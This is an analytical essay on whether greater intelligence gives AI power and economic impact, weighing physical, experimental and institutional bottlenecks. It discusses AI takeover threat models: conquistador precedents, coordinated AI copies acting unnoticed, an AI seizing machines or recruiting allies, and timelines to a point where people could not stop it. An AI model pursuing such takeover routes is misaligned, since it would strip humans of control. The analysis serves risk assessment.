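Differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the gap between humans and AI that people worry about. The Swedish test gives everyone in the top 4% the same score, so it cannot show whether people who are one in a thousand for intelligence gain more power than people who are one in thirty. The five-point IQ gap between doctors and executives is a poor guide to the effects of a gap ten or a hundred times as large.

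Leaders can also have unremarkable intelligence scores even if intelligence matters a great deal for gaining power. Suppose power depends equally on intelligence, ambition, charm and luck, and that these are unrelated. If we measure each in standard deviations from the average, add them up and divide by two, the resulting power score also has a standard deviation of one. About one person in 740 scores 3 or more. People who score 3 are, on average, only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, which is an IQ of about 122. Millions of people have higher IQs than that and no particular power.

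In this example, however, someone with average ambition, charm and luck could also reach a total of 3 by being 6 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. Only about one person in a billion is that intelligent, so we would almost never see anyone gain power this way. Records of human leaders would therefore look much as they do now even if extreme intelligence were enough to gain power. A machine could be much more than 6 standard deviations above the human mean.

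This depends on adding the traits together. If power were instead intelligence multiplied by trust, an AI that nobody trusted would have no power. Patel's argument holds only if authority and trust work more like this and are hard to earn by being clever. The persuasion trials give some reason to doubt the second condition. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers, though being pleasant for ten minutes is much easier than earning enough trust to be put in charge of an army.

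Doctors' low share of power reflects their choices as well as their abilities, since many could probably have run a company but preferred medicine. An AI that sought power would not be held back by such a preference. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that powerful people cannot easily make themselves more intelligent, so they hire physicists instead. This shows that intelligence is valuable to those in power, but it also supports Patel, since the physicists still work for the politicians.

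### Clever people and clever countries

Patel draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that intelligence matters much more for countries than for individuals. In *Hive Mind* (2015), Jones reports that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher pay for a person but about 6% higher average income for a country. At those rates, ten extra points would go with about 10% higher pay for a person and almost 80% higher average income for a country.

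Jones's explanation is that people benefit from the intelligence of those around them. He argues that groups with higher scores save more, cooperate more and can manage complicated joint projects. Suppose a product takes 200 steps, each done by a different worker, and a mistake in any step ruins it. If every worker gets their step right 99% of the time, only 13% of the products work. Replacing one worker with someone who is right 99.9% of the time barely changes this, but replacing all of them raises it to 82%.

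Patel gives the historical example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick gained almost no power from his talent, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire.

The national figures are much less reliable than the Swedish ones. Critics point out that some countries' averages come from small or unrepresentative samples. Wealth also improves health and schooling, which raise test scores, so part of the relationship reflects the effect of income on intelligence. The finding suggests that groups can gain more from intelligence than their members do, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

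If that is right, Patel's argument has different implications for AI, because an AI is easy to copy and so may be more like a country than a person. Patel himself expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. One reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable AI working toward the same goals, in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even notice. Human groups need leaders partly because their members want different things and have different skills. Copies of one system might need far less persuading to work together.

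Copies might not share goals, because each would have its own task and information. They would also have the same weaknesses, so a trick like the one that beats KataGo could be used against all of them. And a group of AIs would still need people to give it property, legal rights and access to machines, at least at first. But the group might get these by being useful, which takes no cunning, and it could become powerful even if none of its members were remarkable.

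### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes quickly gained power over much larger ones. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, collected three cases from the early sixteenth century. He wanted to challenge the idea that a group must be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over, but he warned that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall view.

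Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec Empire, whose capital alone, Tenochtitlán, had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. He succeeded partly through cunning. He learned that the Aztecs' neighbors hated them, and he recruited those neighbors as allies. He then entered the capital as a guest and took the ruler, Montezuma, hostage to give orders through him.

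This fits Patel's view of power surprisingly well, because Cortés relied on Montezuma's authority. It also shows that such authority can be fragile. In 1520 the city's people stopped obeying Montezuma and drove the Spaniards out, killing hundreds. Cortés needed his local allies and a long siege to take the city the following year. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the victory as much to smallpox as to Spanish weapons and strategy.

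Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, under 200. In 1532 he invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him while a large Inca army camped nearby. Many Inca officials kept obeying Atahualpa after his capture. Pizarro had steel swords, armor and horses, and the Incas had just fought a civil war, which began after the previous emperor died, probably in an epidemic. Pizarro also knew how Cortés had defeated the Aztecs, while Atahualpa almost certainly did not.

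Disease explains much less about the third case, in which the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports. The peoples around that ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. Portugal was also tiny and poor compared with India or China. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers and had completed his plan by 1513.

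That overstates his success a little. Aden, which guarded the route to the Red Sea, fought off his attack that same year, and other merchants kept using the route. Afonso also conquered ports rather than whole civilizations. Heavy guns on ships gave him an advantage along the coast that he would not have had inland. His case is good evidence that a small force can seize the few places that matter most, but weaker evidence that it can rule everyone else.

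It is also unclear how much these cases have to do with intelligence. Nobody has shown that Cortés was cleverer than Montezuma, or Pizarro than Atahualpa. In Luuk's terms, the conquistadors had more knowledge and better tools, and could use a trick their victims had never seen. An AI might gain similar advantages by thinking, but the people it faces might already know such tricks from history.

Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the small force won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, a Spanish commander whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, marched into Florida with about 300 men. He had steel, horses and guns too, but only four of the men who marched inland survived. A fair estimate of a small force's chances must count every such expedition, including those now obscure because they failed.

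Cortés's alliances may be the part of his conquest most relevant to AI. The people who fought beside him thought they were defeating an old enemy with the help of some useful foreigners, not handing Mexico to Spain, and many of them understood the consequences only later. A government or company that is losing to a rival could likewise see a powerful AI as a useful ally, and the AI would not need to be unusually persuasive to win its support.

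All three conquerors also depended on steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, which other people had spent centuries developing, and Afonso received support from Portugal throughout his campaigns. An AI with an excellent plan and plenty of human allies would still need equipment of its own, which someone would have to build.

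## Experiments, machines and materials as limits

Building equipment takes materials, machines and time, and inventing new equipment usually takes experiments too. Any of these can become a bottleneck, an input that thinking cannot replace and that limits overall progress once thinking is abundant. If bottlenecks are common, a brilliant AI might spend most of its time waiting for cells to grow or parts to arrive. Transformative impact might then come decades after capable AI, as Ruth expected in the earlier example, rather than a year after, as Ana expected.

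### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five factors that hold intelligence back, and suggests ways around most of them.

| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments take months | Experiments on cells that answer the same question |
| Lack of data | Physicists cannot choose between theories | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Each part of human metabolism affects many others | Tools that measure or change one part precisely |
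| Rules and habits | The law requires clinical trials | Better-run trials, or science that makes some of them unnecessary |
| Laws of physics | A chip can hold only so many transistors | None |

Amodei expects these factors to constrain intelligence heavily at first. He thinks AI would find ways around more of them over time, though some would never disappear. Many biologists are more pessimistic because they think AI can analyze data better but cannot produce better data. Amodei answers that he has in mind a virtual biologist that would design experiments, invent new ways of measuring things, and direct laboratory robots or people as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

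Even so, Amodei expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold, not a hundredfold, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a century of progress requires ten rounds of experiments, each building on the last and taking at least six months. The whole process would then take at least five years, however many AI systems worked on it. More laboratories could run more experiments in each round, but they could not reduce this minimum. He is therefore open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very skeptical of a hundred years in one.

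In his 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Amodei still expects about a century of progress in a decade, and still notes that the physical world may respond too slowly for a fast AI. But he gives such limits much less weight than before. He considers an AI's lack of a body the best objection to the idea that it could take over the world. He answers that it could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up the development of robots, or pay people. On jobs, he predicts that the need for physical work will protect people for a while, but probably not for long.

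The essay also contains an example of a lasting bottleneck. Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and he wants democracies to keep them from China. He thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips. If he is right, China's many talented engineers have not quickly made up for the missing machines.

### A model of research

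In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones builds a model to answer Amodei's question about the returns to intelligence. Research in the model consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, growing cells and analyzing results. People can do all the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes as well as AI, can do some of them. The speed-up from AI depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them, and how much the slow tasks hold back the fast ones.

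A number called theta (θ) measures this last effect. If *r* is the output at each task, progress is proportional to

R = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Different values of θ give different kinds of average. In the table, research has two equally important tasks, each with an initial output of 1. AI then raises one task's output to 100.

| θ | Kind of average | R after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 |
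| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 |
| −∞ (as a limit) | The lower of the two | 1 |

If θ is −1, even infinite output at the first task cannot raise R above 2. Jones uses −1 in his main examples because it is roughly the median estimate across hundreds of fields.

With this value, research behaves like a project done in successive steps, where doubling the money for a step halves the time it takes. For a given budget, the project finishes soonest when each step's share of the money equals its share of the time. In the United States and other rich countries, about a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. If all of this pays for machine tasks, those tasks take about a third of the time.

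Suppose machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. A third of research time would disappear, making research 1.5 times as fast. Those tasks would also cost nothing, so the remaining steps would get 1.5 times as much money and finish 1.5 times as fast. The total speed-up would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If *h* is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI cannot improve, the largest possible speed-up is

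1 / h²

Much of the money for "machines" pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, it can improve a sixth of the spending, so *h* is 5/6 and the largest speed-up is 1.44.

So far, people have kept all their own tasks, which account for two-thirds of spending. If AI takes over 25% of those tasks and machines become infinitely good at everything they do, *h* falls to 0.75 × 2/3, or 1/2, and research becomes 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90%, *h* falls to 1/15 and research becomes 225 times as fast.

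Jones counts AI as transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. A tenfold speed-up requires *h* to be at most 0.316, so AI would have to take over about 53% of people's tasks. If more than half of researchers' work has to happen outside a computer, a data center full of geniuses is not enough for a tenfold speed-up. Amodei's tenfold speed-up for biology is right at this threshold, so it is consistent with Jones's model. Whether it is realistic depends largely on how much of biologists' work AI can take over.

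### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Infinite intelligence is a useful limiting case, but the model also works for finite improvements. The next table shows the speed-up when machines initially do half of all research tasks, as in Jones's examples.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
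| 0% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

An infinitely capable AI that takes over a quarter of people's tasks speeds research up less than a merely good one that takes over 90% of them. Once the easy tasks take almost no time, doing them faster saves almost nothing, while each further task that AI takes over removes one of the remaining delays. Automating every task with machines no better than today's would make research only 2.25 times as fast, but machines 4.4 times as productive would make it ten times as fast.

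The right-hand column is very optimistic, because its figures are based on telescopes and centrifuges becoming infinitely productive along with AI. If AI can improve only half of the existing machine tasks, as in the 1.44 example, taking over 90% of people's work speeds research up at most 18-fold instead of 225-fold. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to take over 78% of people's tasks, and even automating all of them speeds research up at most 36-fold.

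The results also depend heavily on θ. Assuming all machines could improve without limit, AI would need to take over only 30% of people's tasks for a tenfold speed-up if θ were −0.5, but 68% if it were −2.

Jones adds that research bottlenecks are followed by bottlenecks in the economy. If two equally important industries combine as a harmonic average, and better technology makes one of them infinitely productive, total output only doubles. Similarly, a cure for heart disease does not help someone who then develops dementia. A speed-up may also shrink over time as the easier discoveries run out.

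However, modest speed-ups compound over time. Jones considers an increase in productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about 1.44 times as fast. After 150 years, people would be almost 50 times as productive as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. The difference would be enormous, but most people alive today would see little of it.

Because the model is about money, it leaves out one of Amodei's main limits, the time that experiments take. In the model, research with ten times the budget goes ten times as fast, but more money can only buy more mice, not make them age faster. The model may therefore overstate the possible speed-up in fields where experiments have to be done in sequence. It may also understate the total research AI could bring about, because a richer world could afford a much larger research budget.

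### When intelligence saturates

Once something has been invented, producing it also has physical limits. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector includes everything that people can do remotely. The physical sector includes work that needs a body or a machine in a particular place, even if it also takes a lot of thought, as surgery and classroom teaching do.

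Kording, a neuroscientist, writes in his newsletter that infinite intelligence would not let a baseball player catch every ball, because some are too fast or too far away (*Intelligence saturation*). Each increase in intelligence helps less than the one before, until the player's muscles set the limit.

Suppose the economy's total output is the harmonic average of its physical output and its intelligence output, and both start at 1. The table shows how total output changes as AI multiplies intelligence output while physical output stays at 1. The last column shows the ordinary average, which would be total output if the two were perfect substitutes.

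| Intelligence output | Total output if the economy needs both | Total output if one can replace the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | about 500,000 |

Kording and Marinescu use a more detailed model with the same property. They think the economy needs both thinking and physical work, so the returns to intelligence saturate no matter how fast AI grows. In their main simulations, they borrow a figure for how well machines can replace workers in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to how well thinking can replace physical work. They see the choice between the two columns as the main disagreement between economists and AI researchers, and Kording argues that researchers could and should measure which column is closer to the truth.

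The physical column can rise above 1, however, because in the model people who lose desk jobs to AI move into physical work. Kording and Marinescu note that about 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic. If all of them switched to physical jobs, the number of physical workers would grow 2.5-fold. Output would grow less, because more workers would share the same tools and buildings.

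As evidence for saturation, they point out that computers became far cheaper but raised economic growth only moderately. This is a fair reason to doubt that AI tools that help with parts of a job will raise growth much. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can do whole jobs and decide what to do next, because until recently computers needed a person to do those things.

### Robots and better experiments

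Robots are the most obvious way for AI to do the remaining physical tasks. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots improve much more slowly than software. A reader replying to Kording's newsletter suggested that robots may mainly lack intelligence rather than better motors and joints. If so, advances in AI would soon improve robots too, and much of the physical sector would become part of the intelligence sector.

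Someone would still have to build the robots. If robots now did 1% as much physical work as people and their number doubled every year, they would match people in less than seven years and do a thousand times as much as today after ten. If their number doubled only every five years, they would take 33 years to match people. A physical limit like this delays the effects of AI but doesn't permanently cap them, so the doubling time matters more to timelines than today's number of robots. Materials and energy would slow the doubling at some point, but nobody knows when.

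A better thinker may also need fewer experiments. Luuk's simulations, described earlier, showed that good judgment saves the most tests when most hypotheses are wrong. In Jones's model, needing fewer experiments would reduce the work in laboratory tasks even if people and ordinary instruments still did all of them. If AI took over half of people's tasks, the speed-up would be at most 9. If better planning also cut the work in every remaining task to a fifth, the limit would rise to 45. Jones acknowledges that his broad treatment of tasks leaves out some insights about how AI might search for ideas. But an AI cannot always replace an experiment with reasoning. For example, if nobody knows whether a drug damages the liver, someone has to test it.

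The estimate of θ is also open to doubt. It comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated it separately for hundreds of fields and found it negative in all of them. Because they relied on variation in the people who worked together, not in machines, their result concerns how much a weaker colleague holds back a stronger one. That may differ from how much a slow microscope holds back a superintelligent AI. Jones replies that the same analysis applies to machines.

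The true value for AI could be higher or lower. A single AI could do all the thinking on a project equally well, so it would have no weak coauthor. Scientists can also change their methods over a few years to use less of whatever is scarce. On the other hand, nothing makes up for a missing clinical trial, whereas an able researcher can partly make up for a weak colleague.

Separately from the study, Jones estimates that one of the large calculations economists routinely run would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly that much. Telescopes and microscopes likewise vastly improved on human eyesight without causing explosive scientific progress. These examples are good evidence that excelling at a few tasks does little to speed up a whole field, but they don't show how many tasks AI will eventually take over.

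Jones and Amodei draw different lessons from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. Jones points out that it vastly improved one task without speeding up drug design much. Amodei takes it as proof that AI can solve an important biological problem far better than people who had worked on it for decades. Both could be right, because AlphaFold did not choose research questions or run experiments. An AI that also did those things would be a better test of Amodei's prediction.

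### Mathematics in 2026

Jones expects fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, to speed up enormously, and fields that depend on experiments to speed up modestly. The first half of this prediction has held up very well. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was AI systems winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By early December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal AI models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem of all.

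An OpenAI release in October shows that solving open math problems can take little besides thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained results on 372 open problems, 63% of them full solutions. A typical result took about three hours of computing, at an estimated cost of roughly $100 to $1,000. Computers can also check proofs, which is the mathematician's equivalent of running an experiment, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in the checking language Lean.

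OpenAI's model got results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. The rest presumably needed more or better thinking, since none required laboratory work. This is what we would expect if returns to intelligence are high, with further gains in ability bringing further results. However, counts of solved problems do not give a clean estimate of Jones's speed-up, because his model measures progress per dollar of research spending.

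Other bottlenecks are already appearing. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who worries that AI is using up good open problems faster than people can replace them. He adds that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumor can send AI systems rushing to solve the problem first. A shortage of worthwhile questions would limit a field even if answers took almost no effort to find, though AI might also learn to pose good questions.

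Few of the results have changed anything outside mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical uses for the October results, but he has no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. He notes that people could also let AI understand and apply the ideas. For now, mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI's abilities can advance much faster than its impact on the physical world.

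### Proteins and drugs

Protein design depends on experiments more than mathematics does but less than medicine does. A computer can propose a protein in minutes, but only a laboratory test can show whether it works. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The company Onava made and tested the proteins.

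The main test was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialized programs supplied the sequences of building blocks and picked the best candidates. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The article compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program. Results varied between targets, with 18 successes for one target and only 1 for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

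A model that designed proteins perfectly would have had 322 successes instead of 35, about nine times as many from the same laboratory work, so there is still a good deal to gain from better thinking at this stage. The models succeeded more often when they had more to start from. When they redesigned the parts of small antibodies that attach to the target, 128 of 182 versions (70%) attached.

A newer internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time on a computer test in which the design has to include a given structural feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. 凤凰网 notes that this result has not yet been tested in laboratory experiments.

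Attaching to the target is also only the first step toward a drug. As oaoage points out, researchers must still test whether the protein ignores other targets, stays stable, has the desired effect and is safe. The last of these tests involve people, and Kording considers human trials a resource that can grow only slowly.

Suppose a drug spends four years in the laboratory and six in trials. An AI that finished the laboratory work instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. A tenfold speed-up would also require cutting the trials to one year.

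Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it helps. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an increase in the recovery rate from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 patients in each group, while detecting an increase from 50% to 90% takes only about 20. Amodei therefore thinks a better drug designer could shorten trials, without changing how they are run, by producing drugs whose benefits are obvious.

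This argument is stronger for showing that a drug works than for showing that it is safe. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 40 people, however well the drug worked. Some benefits also take a long time to appear. Drugs against ageing might need decades of testing unless researchers find a reliable early sign that they work. Amodei considers such a sign perhaps the most important thing still missing.

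Biology accounts for only part of the delay. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, far faster than usual, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

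## Institutions as limits, and which limits would stop a takeover

The quick approval of the COVID-19 vaccines was an exception. Most new technology has to wait until companies, professions, courts and customers are ready to change how they work. Economists call the adoption of a technology by people, firms and governments its diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's diffusion to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

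### Why useful technology spreads slowly

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and society reorganizes around them. A better AI model completes only the first stage.

The last stage can take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric machinery spread widely but barely raised productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to learn by experiment what worked.

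Fear of mistakes slows adoption further. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting treatment that had already begun. After a failure like that, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool for longer. Medical device regulation and the risk of malpractice suits against doctors also slow adoption.

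Organizations also learn slowly from one another, because much of what their staff know is not written down and privacy rules limit what they can share. Each organization may therefore have to work out for itself how to use AI well.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, "external to those systems". An AI that redesigned itself overnight would face the same regulators and cautious hospitals. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of the delay is well known.

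A more capable AI could still influence limits outside itself by writing better evidence for regulators, training a company's staff or lobbying for a change in the law. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent AI to help its developers cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because nobody could safely let bad software practice on public roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that much of the delay came from how much experience current AI needs, which could fall. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

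### How far AI had spread by late 2026

By early December 2026, 25% of US business establishments were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. In October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

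The longer trend is harder to interpret because the Bureau changed its question. Tabarrok (2026) writes in *AI and Employment* that the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The reported share then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function.

More people use AI than these figures suggest, but most use it lightly. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for work (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Only 28% of employees use AI at least weekly, according to a study described in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026).

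Nordqvist's source, a national survey, estimates that people used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours and that it saved them 2.2% of all work hours. In a 40-hour week, the saving is 53 minutes for the average worker and about two hours for the average user. Frequent users mostly save time on searching and writing, and most report no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

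Narayanan and Kapoor had cited an estimate that people used AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in August 2024 as a sign of slow diffusion. The share therefore grew between twofold and thirteenfold in less than two years. If it now doubled every two years, people would be using AI for half of all work hours within about six years. That would be fast compared with the adoption of electricity, although those hours would include work that people still do themselves.

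Profits have responded much less. In a McKinsey survey, 37% of companies said AI had affected their bottom line (Estrada, 2026, *The companies getting the most from AI*), almost the same share as in 2025 (Bada, 2026, *L'investissement IA grimpe, l'impact sur les profits fait du surplace, selon McKinsey*). Yet in the same survey, 40% of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue were using AI agents at scale, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

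*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three years.

The history of electricity would lead us to expect wide use of AI with little gain. But an economy at the start of a much faster change could look the same, since firms would have to buy AI and learn to use it before it raised their profits. The surveys also average over several years, and for most of that time AI was much weaker than it is now.

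### Fast models and slow organizations

AI could improve quickly and still diffuse slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organizational change to set the pace of its effects on society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents.

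They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with people who treat today's institutions as fixed. In their view, someone who points out that clinical trials would delay new drugs has correctly identified a bottleneck, but should also ask whether trials could be faster. Computer simulations might replace some tests, and governments could redesign the approval process.

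Institutional limits are less predictable than physical ones because governments can change them quickly. A legislature could remove a two-year approval process in an afternoon, but it couldn't speed up the construction of a chip factory nearly as much. A forecast that assumes institutions will stay slow is therefore partly a forecast of politics, and it would be wrong if governments seriously pursued the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

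### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users will determine what happens, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open a chatbot on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that figures on AI use need a closer look. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Even that use is fairly safe if the doctor still makes the decision.

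The argument is stronger for the three groups that the AI Futures Project considers most important: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own systems and face few rules on internal use. METR's assessment of Anthropic has shown how much internal use can speed up their research. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and in September 2026 Fortune reported that the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok.

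Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A government that believes it is in such a competition has a strong reason to adopt AI before fully trusting it.

The economic impact of AI depends mostly on how soon a typical organization adopts it, while the danger may depend on how soon the first one does. Suppose 21 armies would put AI in charge of important weapons after delays of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 years. The average delay is ten years, but one army does it immediately. The others might then shorten their own delays to keep up.

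Narayanan and Kapoor point out that recklessness can also be bad for business. Waymo, the most careful of the companies developing self-driving cars, became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, and it lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think regulation that makes companies pay for the harm they cause can stop them from neglecting safety to compete, as it did in food, mining and aviation.

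This works best when accidents are public and someone can trace them to the company responsible. Neither condition holds for an AI company's internal research or for secret military projects. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual pressures. They therefore say little about one of the three groups that worry the AI Futures Project most.

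An AI gains little power from wide use, even by bold organizations, if the work is harmless. Chatbots that summarize memos for three million people have far less power than an AI that commands troops. The AI Futures Project also concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, though it doesn't think they are insurmountable.

### Superhuman before widespread

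Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, estimated these delays in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and thinks there is a 50% chance of it by 2034. The table shows his estimates of how long four further developments would take after AGI.

| Development after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
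|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

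Alexander bases his ten-year estimate for diffusion partly on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it became invaluable for them. AI has spread faster so far, and it could speed up its own adoption by doing IT work and training staff. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer delay, but he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's cars by only about five years.

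He bases his estimate of four years for superhuman ability on how fast AI has already improved. In chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. He admits that AI might improve more slowly beyond the human level, where there is less human work to learn from.

If these estimates are right, AI will probably surpass the best human thinkers while many offices are still learning to use AI that only matches their employees. Slow adoption would then not mean that AI was still weak. This order of events is more plausible than the exact dates, because one laboratory could develop the ability, while millions of workplaces have to adopt AI for it to spread.

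Alexander nevertheless puts the point of no return at ten years, not four. He thinks an AI would probably need either superhuman ability and wide diffusion, or the ability to produce a century of technology in a year and some unknown amount of diffusion. He calls the number "hand-wavey" and thinks it could be lower if AI became superhuman at persuasion first. On his view, some barriers to diffusion also protect people from a takeover.

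### What each limit would stop

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap. They expect slow economic effects because better AI will not remove the barriers to diffusion. They expect AI to be safe because they think people can control it without first giving it the right values. A limit that supports one expectation may not support the other.

| Limit | Does it delay economic impact? | Does it hinder a takeover? |
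|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Yes, in medicine | Hardly at all |
| Consumer habit | Yes | A little |
| Slow experiments | Yes | Partly |
| Scarce robots | Yes | Yes, unless people do the work |
| Human-run power and chip supply | Not much | Yes, while people control it |
| Computing capacity | Yes | Partly |
| Legal authority | Yes | Yes, if people enforce it |

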